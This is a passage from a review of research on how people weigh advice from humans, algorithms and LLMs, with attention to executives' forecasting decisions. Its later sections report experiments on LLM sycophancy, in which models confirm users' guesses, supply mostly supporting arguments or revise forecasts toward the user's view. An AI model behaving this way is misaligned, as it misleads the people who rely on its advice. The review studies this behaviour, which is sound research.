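In the second study, 63 undergraduates estimated tuition fees at seven universities, saw another student's answers and revised their own. Those who felt more powerful in their relationships gave the advice less weight, with a correlation of −0.33. Some other trait might explain this correlation, so the next two studies manipulated how powerful participants felt.

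The researchers asked 254 adults from an online panel to estimate the value of coins in three jars. One group then wrote for two minutes about a time when they had power over others, another about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone then saw advice that was correct to the nearest dollar. The high-power group gave the advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 in the low-power group and 0.26 in the control group. The difference between high and low power accounted for about 5% of the variation in weights. Participants had made their first estimates before the writing exercise, so power could not have affected the accuracy of those estimates.

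The fourth study repeated the exercise with 126 undergraduates, who estimated tuition fees and this time received real answers of varying quality from earlier students as advice. The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the low-power group. The high-power group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, and the low-power group's by $8,748. The paper presents this as evidence that power makes people less accurate, but the difference in accuracy is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086).

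High-power participants in both experiments were more confident in their first estimates, although these were no more accurate. It is less clear whether confidence explains the whole effect of power. Controlling for confidence, the standardised effect shrank only from −0.16 to −0.14 in the coin experiment, but from −0.21 to −0.11 in the final experiment.

Tost and colleagues suggest that competitiveness also plays a part. An expert has knowledge that the decision-maker needs, which gives the expert some power over her. A powerful person may see this as a threat, treat the exchange as a contest over who is right, and become more confident in her own answer. In their first experiment, 107 students guessed people's weights from photographs, wrote about having power, lacking it or going to the supermarket, and then guessed again with advice. Those who felt more powerful used the advice less.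 Two further experiments varied the advisor's experience or past performance. People with low or neutral power gave more weight to experts than to novices, while those with high power discounted both. In a fourth experiment, the researchers made powerful participants feel cooperative towards their advisors, and these participants gave experts more weight than novices.

These findings predict that executives will discount an LLM's advice more than other people do. If the effects were the same size for LLM advice, power would lower the weight given to it by roughly 0.06 to 0.09. With a gap of 40,000 sets between the director's forecast and the LLM's, she would move her forecast toward the LLM's by 2,400 to 3,600 fewer sets than someone without her power would. Some surveys of executives appear to contradict this prediction.

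It may not fully hold for LLM advice. An executive usually asks an LLM for advice, whereas Tost and colleagues' argument is about experts who offer it uninvited. An LLM also can't take her job or embarrass her in a meeting, so she may feel less need to compete with it. Greater confidence could still make her discount its advice. But Harvey and Fischer's experienced judges took more advice when the stakes were high, and executives make many high-stakes decisions.

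Writing about power for a few minutes is also very different from holding it for ten years. An executive who was promoted for her judgment may have good reason to be confident, and she may have learned from serious mistakes to ask for advice. Or she may have spent those years among subordinates who seldom contradicted her. A short writing exercise can't reproduce any of this, so its effect could be smaller or larger than that of real power.

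### What people learn from advice

Most advice experiments test whether people improve their answer to the question they got advice on. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) tested whether advice also improves their first answer to the next question.

In the first of three experiments, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. They practised on ten distances without advice, then estimated another twenty with or without it. In the second phase, students without advice were off by an average of 70% in their first estimates. Students who had received advice on earlier questions were off by 49% in their first estimates if the advice always came from the same advisor, and by 46% if the advisor changed. Their final estimates were about 28 percentage points more accurate than those of students without advice. Only 5 of those points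 came from moving towards the advice on the current question, and the rest were already present in their first estimates.

The other two experiments produced similar results. In one, 132 students guessed the weights of household objects, with advice from the best, median or worst performer in an earlier test. The average error in first estimates was 84% with the best advisor and 120% with the median one, compared with 199% for students who got no advice. In the other, 160 students estimated distances again, and the error in first estimates fell from about 62% to 34% for those with the best advisor. Telling students how good their advisor was made no significant difference. Across the three experiments, learning accounted for at least three-quarters of the benefit of good advice.

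Schultze and colleagues think the advice taught students the right scale. Someone who keeps guessing too high notices that the advisor's figures are lower and lowers her next guess. The director presumably knows roughly how many sets her company sells, so she has less to learn this way. She might learn more from an LLM when she enters a new market or values an unfamiliar kind of business.

Bad advice did not significantly worsen the students' later estimates. But the worst advisors were off by 146% on distances and 523% on weights, and participants could often tell that the advice was poor. An executive would have more trouble spotting the error in LLM forecasts that were consistently 15% too high and came with plausible reasons. Her own forecasts might gradually become too optimistic as well.

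The usual measure would miss much of that influence. Suppose that next year the director would have estimated 100,000 sets without the LLM, but a season of its optimistic forecasts has raised her first estimate to 115,000. The LLM now forecasts 130,000, and she orders 120,000. The formula gives a weight of 5,000/15,000, or 0.33. The weight would be 20,000/30,000, or 0.67, if it were measured from her original 100,000.

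## Experiments on advice from statistical algorithms

Statistical formulas, such as one fitted to the director's past sales, usually give good advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies on health and behaviour in which formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. It is less clear whether people follow that advice. The same paper reports that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people give the same advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it.

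### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In the first of Dietvorst and colleagues' five studies, 361 people at a university laboratory, mostly in their early twenties, played admissions officers at a business school. They used eight facts about each of a set of real past students, such as test scores and work experience, to predict the student's performance as a percentile of the class. A statistical model did the same. Three groups first practised on 15 students. One group saw how its own predictions compared with the students' actual percentiles, one saw how the model's compared, and one saw both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the actual result.

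In the three studies that used this task, people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the model's results and the human's, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even the people who saw the model do better chose it less often than those who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

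Two of the studies, with 410 and 1,036 online workers, instead had people rank US states by their number of departing air passengers. People's errors on this task were almost twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model perform still made them less likely to bet on it. The effect wasn't always big. In the larger study, among people who thought the model came closer to perfection than they did, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

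Participants began with unrealistic expectations of both the model and themselves. In the larger airline study, the control group thought the model would get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. Seeing the model's results reduced confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger mistakes reduced confidence in the human in only one. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. People may therefore think a model is more likely than a person to keep making the same mistake.

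Participants had to rely on the model entirely or not at all, which is unusual in business. If the model's errors were unrelated to the human errors, the best weight for the model would have been roughly 0.6 in the business school task and 0.8 in the airline task, so participants should have preferred the model.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues used the standard judge-advisor experiment and changed only the description of the advisor. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, described as coming from either "an algorithm" or earlier participants. The true weight was 164 pounds. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants'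 estimates.

The result held for less mathematical questions. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, the weights were 0.37 for the algorithm's advice and 0.21 for human advice. When 286 people predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers described the dating experiment to 119 academics, many of them specialists in judgment, and asked them to predict the weights. On average, the academics expected people to favour the human advice by 0.14.

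People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's (algorithm appreciation) and still give the algorithm too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's came from averaging 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, but the appropriate weights were about 0.5 and close to 1. They therefore underused the algorithm's advice by more than the person's.

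### How the findings fit together

Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also either preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any results. The two papers mostly describe different stages of using an algorithm. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper as if it had found a general dislike of algorithms.

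*Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed data from an earlier paper on medical AI, which had claimed that patients always prefer a human provider. It found that patients preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. Perhaps people become more willing to use an algorithm when a summary shows that it is more accurate, but less willing when they watch it make mistakes one at a time.

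Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task without any practice results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to have the algorithm determine their bonus, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were likewise more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves. Some apparent algorithm aversion is therefore probably egocentric discounting, which would also apply to advice from a human. An executive with her own forecast is in the situation where participants were less likely to choose the algorithm.

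People also trust algorithms more on some subjects than others. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with over 56,000 participants. In one, the researchers ran online advertisements for advice from a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of viewers clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithmic one. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. The researchers conclude that people trust algorithms for tasks that seem objective and measurable, and distrust them for tasks that seem to need intuition. They found that people consider hiring subjective, so a chief executive might accept an algorithm's sales forecast but reject its choice of finance director.

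Logg and colleagues may have found more appreciation for algorithmic predictions about dates because their participants were guessing a stranger's tastes, and the human alternative was a group of other survey participants. Someone seeking advice about their own love life may reasonably want more than such a guess.

Castelo and colleagues also changed how much people relied on an algorithm by describing the task or the algorithm differently. When people used an algorithm to predict a stock index, their reliance on it averaged 0.41 if stock prices were described as driven by numerical indicators and 0.22 if they were described as driven by feelings. Among participants who had first read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, the gap narrowed to 0.40 versus 0.36. LLMs routinely demonstrate such abilities by writing poems and sympathetic emails, so executives may be less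 reluctant to consult an LLM than a formula on subjective matters.

Finally, a choice and a weight measure different things. If the director gave a formula a weight of 0.45, she would count as taking a lot of advice in Logg and colleagues' main experiments. If she had to choose one forecast, she might well choose her own and look averse to the formula. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because Logg and colleagues also found appreciation when people had to choose. Stated preferences are also a poor guide to how far advice moves people. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* reports that judges preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, yet neither preference affected how far the advice moved them. They responded mainly to how close the advice was to their own view and how confident the advisor was. Measures of speed and agreement can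 also lead to different conclusions. In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept algorithmic advice than human advice but agreed with it just as often.

### Professionals who ignored both

Logg and colleagues also tested 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Their average age was 46, and they made forecasts at work more often than the 301 online workers in the comparison group. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph. They also estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally start to leave the European Union before July 2017. The advice on these three events came from a public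 forecasting tournament.

The online workers gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, less than the weight of 0.3 common in such experiments. Rebholz (2023), which appears to reanalyze the same data, also found that the professionals did not distinguish between the two sources. The professionals seem to have had no special objection to algorithms.

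Logg and colleagues scored the forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the online workers were more accurate when it was labelled as an algorithm's, because they moved their forecasts further towards the advice.

That loss of accuracy was measured on only three events. The advice gave Tesla a 20% chance of reaching a delivery threshold, which looked good when the company fell 3,770 cars short. It gave sanctions a 12% chance, which looked bad when the United States imposed them on December 29. If Tesla had delivered slightly more cars, ignoring the advice might have looked wise. The average of many forecasters usually deserves considerable weight, so the professionals were probably wrong to dismiss it. But the experiment is stronger evidence that they discounted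 advice than that discounting advice generally reduces accuracy.

This is the closest older evidence on experienced decision-makers such as executives. The professionals had reason to think, as executives do, that they knew more than a stranger about some of the questions. But unlike executives, they had nothing at stake beyond a raffle for an iPad and would not have to explain their answers.

### Letting people change the forecast

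People may reject algorithms partly because they can't intervene when a forecast looks wrong, so giving them some control might make them more willing to use one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* with 288 laboratory participants, aged 22 on average, who predicted high school students' scores on a mathematics test. The researchers told them that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose the model. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 predictions with their own.

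Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by 4.7 on average. Those who couldn't change the model's forecasts made their own without seeing them, and differed from the model by 18.7 percentiles on average. Because the model was better than most participants, the option to adjust made their forecasts more accurate. A later study in the paper found that the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected people's willingness to use the model. In another, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied and kept more confidence in the model after it erred. Over time, people with a limit on their adjustments were more accurate than those without one.

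An executive can ask an LLM to revise its advice as often as she likes, which probably makes her more willing to use it. In these experiments, the statistical model's forecast stayed the same when participants made their adjustments, so they could see how far they had moved from it. An LLM can instead change its own forecast to bring it closer to the user's view.

Suppose the director objects that 140,000 sets feels too high. The LLM then suggests 115,000, and she orders that number. Her weight on its latest advice is 15/15, or 1, so she appears to have deferred to the LLM completely. Her weight on its first answer is 15/40, or about 0.38. A revision prompted by a new fact may improve on the first forecast, but one prompted only by her reluctance mostly reflects her own opinion. She could avoid this problem and keep the benefit of control by saving the first forecast and adjusting it herself,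 if at all, within a limit she set beforehand.

### Automation bias

Research on aviation raised the opposite worry. As airliners took over more of the work of flying, psychologists studied what happened when crews monitored an automated system that was nearly always right. In simulated flight tasks in the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues found two kinds of mistake. People missed problems that the automated aid failed to flag, although people working without an aid tended to notice them. They also followed wrong recommendations when other reliable instruments contradicted the aid. The researchers called this automation bias. (Later experiments tested whether holding people accountable reduces it.)

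*Algorithm, expert, or both?* treats algorithm appreciation and automation bias together as the opposite of algorithm aversion, but they are different. Algorithm appreciation can be justified, because an accurate formula deserves a high weight. Automation bias means following a decision aid, or failing to look beyond it, when other evidence should have prevented the mistake.

A person who expects machines to be perfect can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* calls this expectation a "perfect automation schema", which leads people to treat any error as proof that the whole system is inadequate. Suppose a director uses a formula to forecast sales for two years. In the first year she sees no errors, so she has little reason to check the figures and misses subtle mistakes. Then the formula forecasts record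 sales for a month when the factory is closed. She stops trusting it and starts overruling good forecasts too. The average weight she gives the formula over the two years might look moderate, although it was too high in the first year and too low in the second.

Perfectionism is probably not the whole explanation. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, even the groups that tended to reject the model still rated it as more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction. Lack of time can also outweigh a person's beliefs about algorithms. Someone averse to them in principle may still follow one late on a Friday because checking it would take an hour.

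### Where the debate stands

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 suggest that neither aversion nor appreciation is the general rule. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the decision doesn't need to account for someone's individual circumstances. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations, a medium effect. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales as an example of a task that meets both conditions, which suggests that people would prefer AI for the director's question.

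The preference for AI is an average, and results vary a lot between studies. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, about 80% of new studies in the favourable conditions should find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find mild aversion. Coders also rated how analytical and how emotional each decision was, but these ratings did not significantly predict appreciation. This is some evidence against Castelo and colleagues' explanation, although analytical tasks and objective tasks aren't quite the same. Appreciation was also stronger in what people said than in what they did.

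*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants, mostly about consumers. It found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, which had shrunk over two decades. For judgments of competence and performance, the aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. Responses were less negative in business and management than in areas such as transport and public safety, and effects were generally smaller in more realistic studies. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reported a preregistered experiment in which people judged whether answers to economic questions were correct. They did not systematically favour answers from human economists over answers from AI chatbots.

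So a company cannot assume that its managers will resist an algorithm. It would do better to ask whether they think the algorithm is good at the particular task and whether they have seen it fail. Managers do still override algorithms their companies have deployed. The articles in the first meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so they provide very little evidence about how people respond to ChatGPT and its successors.

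### A number without an argument

The algorithms in these experiments usually gave a figure without reasons. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm was, the most common answers described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. Few executives would describe their conversations with an LLM that way. If people gave algorithms more weight because they associated them with calculation, they may not do the same for an LLM, which answers in prose.

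Dietvorst and colleagues could show participants 15 forecasts from one model doing one task, each beside the correct answer. An executive rarely gets such a record from an LLM. She asks it about demand in March, a dismissal in April and an acquisition in May, perhaps after the provider has replaced the model, and she learns the outcomes months later or not at all. The mistakes she notices are likely to be small factual ones, such as the wrong name for a competitor's chief executive. She might reject a sound forecast because of such a mistake, or trust a bad one because she found none.

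## Experiments on advice from language models

Since 2023 researchers have been adapting the older experiments on human and algorithmic advice to LLMs, again mostly with students and online workers. Because the models change faster than papers are published, results from before 2025 are a poor guide to how accurate or persuasive LLMs are now, but we can still learn something from them about how people treat advice they think comes from a chatbot.

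### Chatbots, peers and experts

Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, gave 118 Berkeley undergraduates, mostly business students, multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects. For each question, the students divided 100% among four possible answers, saw an answer from GPT-3.5, and could then change their percentages. Some read that the advice came from an "AI chatbot" and others that it came from an "expert". The weight of advice is the rise in the percentage on the recommended answer, divided by the largest possible rise. A student who goes from 40% to 58% has moved 18 points out of a possible 60, which is a weight of 0.3.

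Over 2,828 questions, the label made no significant difference. Students gave the chatbot's answers a weight of about 0.33 when the answers came without reasons, close to the usual result for human advice. Zhang calculates that the students underweighted the advice by more than 50% and would have scored better by trusting it more. Egocentric discounting therefore also occurred when the advisor was a chatbot, at least among students who had already committed to an answer.

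Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, got a different result at Osaka University. In their experiment, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by an early language model and some by both, and estimated what percentage of each article a human had written. The students then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or from another student, and could revise their own estimate. On average, they gave GPT-4's estimates a weight of 0.59 and other students' estimates a weight of 0.33.

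The two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate, each off by about 28 percentage points on average. The students' own first estimates were off by about 29. The best weight for either kind of advice was therefore about 0.5, so the students gave slightly too much weight to ChatGPT's advice and far too little to each other's. Persuasive writing can't explain the difference, because Fu and Hanaki had told GPT-4 to give only a number.

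In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students and added advice from academic linguists. The students gave the linguists' estimates a weight of 0.55, ChatGPT's 0.51 and those of earlier students 0.32. The linguists were off by 31 points on average, slightly more than ChatGPT. Fu and Hanaki don't draw strong conclusions from this, because they hadn't paid the linguists for accuracy as they had the students. But the students didn't know that when they gave the most weight to the advisors with the best credentials.

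These results can be reconciled. Zhang compared a chatbot with an expert, and participants in Osaka also gave the chatbot and the experts fairly similar weight. People seem to treat an LLM roughly as they would an expert they have never met. If executives do the same, the sales director might give an LLM's forecast more weight than a junior planner's, even when the planner has the better record.

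Zhang's students, who learned the correct answer after every question, did respond to the advisor's mistakes. Zhang estimated how accurate each student should have thought the advisor was, given its answers so far. When that estimate was 10 percentage points higher, students gave the advisor's next answer about 0.06 more weight if they thought it came from a chatbot and 0.05 more if they thought it came from an expert. That difference could easily be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people quickly abandoned a statistical model after seeing it err, but Zhang's students apparently penalized a chatbot's mistakes no more than a person's.

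Students who had used chatbots before also gave the chatbot's advice somewhat more weight. But they significantly misjudged ChatGPT's accuracy on 11 of the 25 subjects, so their general impression of its strengths was unreliable. An executive who never sees the correct answers has only this kind of impression to rely on.

### What reasons add

If Yaniv is right, people should give advice more weight once they know the reasons for it. Some students in Zhang's experiment saw GPT-3.5's written reasoning along with its answer. Their weight on the advice was only about 0.06 higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the reasoning helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

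Moral questions might be different, because they have no agreed answers and an advisor can offer only an argument. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this in May 2023 with 1,269 participants recruited online. Participants considered whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, they read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some saw the recommendation with several sentences of argument, and others saw it alone. The researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT in half of the versions and to a moral advisor in the rest.

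Among people who read ChatGPT's argument for pushing the stranger, 70% judged it right to do so, compared with 27% of those who read its argument against. When ChatGPT gave its advice without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. Advice from a "moral advisor" had slightly more influence, with figures of 75% and 18% with an argument and 78% and 19% without one. However, neither the source of the advice nor the inclusion of an argument made a statistically significant difference.

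Krügel and colleagues conclude that people facing a dilemma will take almost any advice as an easy way out of it. Another possible explanation is that participants already knew the usual arguments on both sides, so ChatGPT's few sentences added nothing. Everyone read the advice before forming a judgment, and there was no comparison group without advice, so the experiment can't show how many people changed their minds. The model is also long out of date. By the time the paper appeared, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and declined to take a side.

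When participants rated the advice afterwards on a scale from 0 to 6, those who had followed ChatGPT gave its advice 4.3 for plausibility if it came with an argument and 3.5 if it didn't. The argument made the advice seem more plausible but didn't make people more likely to follow it. Followers also rated the same words as more plausible when they came from ChatGPT than when they came from a moral advisor, although they thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people followed the advice first and found reasons for it later. If a board asks a chief executive why she accepted an LLM's recommendation on a plant closure, she may in good faith give reasons that she found only after accepting it.

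Neither experiment used obviously terrible reasons. Landes and colleagues did, and their participants seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. Perhaps good reasons add little to the weight people give advice, while visibly bad ones reduce it a lot. If so, writing well helps a model's advice mainly by avoiding reasons that would make readers doubt it.

### Following wrong answers

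Executives can open a chatbot without first writing down an estimate, or choose not to open it at all. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave the same freedom to 1,372 participants from a university laboratory and online. Their three experiments used puzzles that bring a wrong answer quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

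Participants with access to GPT-4o could ask it about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. People with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning.

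The 80% figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the puzzles on which people never asked the chatbot, and because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give without help. People with no chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% of those on which it was set to be right and 32% of those on which it was set to be wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong. If it did so only where people consulted the chatbot, it lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points.

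On perhaps a quarter of the puzzles where people asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they would have been right without it. On most of the others, they would probably have been wrong anyway. Strictly, only the first group counts as overreliance, because there the person's own judgment would have been better. Overall, people with the chatbot did slightly better than people without it, solving about 51% of the puzzles, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

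A quarter is still a lot, but these people may not all have surrendered. The experiment recorded what they typed, so someone who arrived at 10 cents for the bat and ball problem on their own and then saw the chatbot agree would look the same as someone who copied the answer. People also followed correct answers more often than wrong ones, so some of them were checking.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles than people with unlimited time, but were no more likely to follow wrong advice (72% compared with 75%). In the third, with 450 online participants, half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed correct advice slightly more often. So people can become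 more discriminating, although even these participants accepted most of the wrong advice they asked for.

The third experiment combined a stake of 20 cents with prompt feedback, so it can't show which of the two made the difference. This makes the result hard to apply to executives, who usually have far more at stake but rarely get prompt feedback.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the research has significant implications for people who manage others. Anyone could check the puzzles' answers with a minute of arithmetic, but a manager can't check advice about an acquisition that way, so she might catch fewer of an LLM's errors than these participants did. On the other hand, she knows her own business much better than most people know trick questions, and she may notice when a recommendation makes no sense.

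The results seem to contradict egocentric discounting, since Zhang's students gave advice about a third of the weight whether or not it was correct. Much of the difference probably comes from whether people formed an answer before getting advice. Zhang's students had an answer of their own to defend, whereas many of Shaw and Nave's participants asked because they didn't have one. An executive who writes down her forecast before asking an LLM will probably give the LLM's forecast too little weight, while one who asks first will probably give it too much.

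### How sure people become

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence by 12 points (77% with it and 65% without) but raised their accuracy by only about 5 points. Confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence on each puzzle and were just as sure when the chatbot was set to give wrong answers as when it was set to give right ones.

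When participants had the chatbot available, a confidence rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of solving the puzzle correctly. Even so, an executive who feels sure after consulting an LLM should discount some of that confidence, because she would probably have felt about as sure if the advice had been wrong.

Zhang's finding that written reasons helped students spot correct advice is somewhat encouraging. It suggests that, at the time, GPT-3.5's wrong answers often came with reasoning that students could recognize as flawed. But in Shaw and Nave's study, most people accepted wrong answers even though these also came with explanations.

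### When the model agrees

An agreeable model could make this worse. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly rational user who has no wish to hear that she is right, as long as she thinks the model is showing her a fair sample of the evidence.

Their example is a game in which players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Suppose a player thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". She tells the chatbot that she suspects the first, and it shows her 8-10-12. Most sets of even numbers don't go up by two, so 8-10-12 would be strong evidence for her rule if it had been chosen at random from the sets that fit the true rule. If it were ten times as likely under her rule as under the other, her confidence should rise from 50%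 to 10/11, or 91%. But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because of what she had said, and could have picked it whichever rule was true, so her confidence should stay at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that if a chatbot draws its examples from the user's hypothesis, users as a group get no closer to the truth, while each grows more confident in her initial idea. An executive who asks an LLM for companies that succeeded with the strategy she favours is in much the same position.

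In a test of the argument, 557 online participants played three rounds of a rule-guessing game with GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even. With the model's default behaviour, only 6% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points. When the model was instructed to confirm the player's guess, 8% found the rule and confidence rose by 10 points. When the examples were random even numbers, 30% found it and confidence fell by 57 points.

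The default chatbot thus behaved much like one built to confirm people's guesses. It had only a small effect on confidence, and the contrast is large because the random examples lowered people's confidence so much. Most of the people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but they knew they hadn't found it. More of them dropped out before giving a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the model confirmed), which makes the comparison less exact.

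A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 US adults each make ten decisions from a set of 30. The set included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and choosing how much a firm should produce when demand is uncertain, which is similar to the sales director's problem. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after a chat of up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or after a chat with the same models instructed to be more sycophantic. The suggested opening message included the participant's leaning.

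The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it tended to agree and to flatter in all 30 tasks. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were about one standard deviation apart, and the chat closed roughly a fifth of that gap. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of advice like this, and 82% expected it to push the groups further apart. On questions with a correct answer, the chat also made people slightly more accurate.

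With the more sycophantic instructions, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the two groups ended up about as far apart as they would have been with no chat. The extra sycophancy cancelled out the benefit of the advice but did not, on average, make people more extreme.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people adjust for flattery they have come to expect. If the director knows that an LLM will find six arguments for any plan she mentions, she learns very little from six arguments, but would take only three as a warning. On this account, sycophancy does harm when a model is more agreeable than the user realises. This fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less. When the researchers put the same opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026, every model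 gave more support than opposition. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy showed no upward trend since 2024.

The disagreement with Batista and Griffiths probably arose because the model supplied different kinds of information in the two experiments. In the number game it could only supply examples, and it chose ones that fitted the player's guess. In the 30 decisions it also supplied facts, calculations and a fair number of opposing arguments. Both experiments suggest that flattery is a minor problem. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the model's tone did. In the number game, 12% of players ended with the right rule when the chatbot was instructed to praise them enthusiastically, no worse than with the default chatbot. Executives who want to guard against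 sycophancy should therefore worry less about praise and more about which facts the model left out.

People with opposite leanings can also move closer together because both drift towards the model's own preference, as *Advising or Convincing?* describes. On questions of taste or value, nobody can say whether that is an improvement. The chat made people more confident that they had chosen well in both experiments, on subjective as well as objective questions, even though choices improved in only one experiment.

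Other evidence that sycophancy distorts judgment comes from more artificial comparisons. Batista and Griffiths cite two studies. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that short conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic AI made people surer that they were right in personal conflicts and less willing to repair them. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no such effect on political attitudes in the first study, and that the second compared a model told to be sycophantic with one told not to be. An executive usually chooses between a chatbot and her own or a colleague's judgment, and comparisons between two specially instructed models provide little evidence about that choice.

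### Liking advice and acting on it

People often rate LLM advice highly. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies with 210 participants. Experts compared advice from LLMs with the most popular Reddit replies to the same questions. They ranked the LLMs higher overall, for effectiveness and warmth, and as a source they would return to. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so people don't always prefer advice from the more capable model.

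In the charity experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, advice made no significant difference to donations, but people rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisors, with differences of more than 0.9 standard deviations. The experiment used ChatGPT-5.5 and involved 572 online participants, including the human advisors. The money at stake was a £97 lottery prize that participants might win. ChatGPT wrote about 525 words per conversation, eight times as many as the human advisors, and gave reasons and facts more often.

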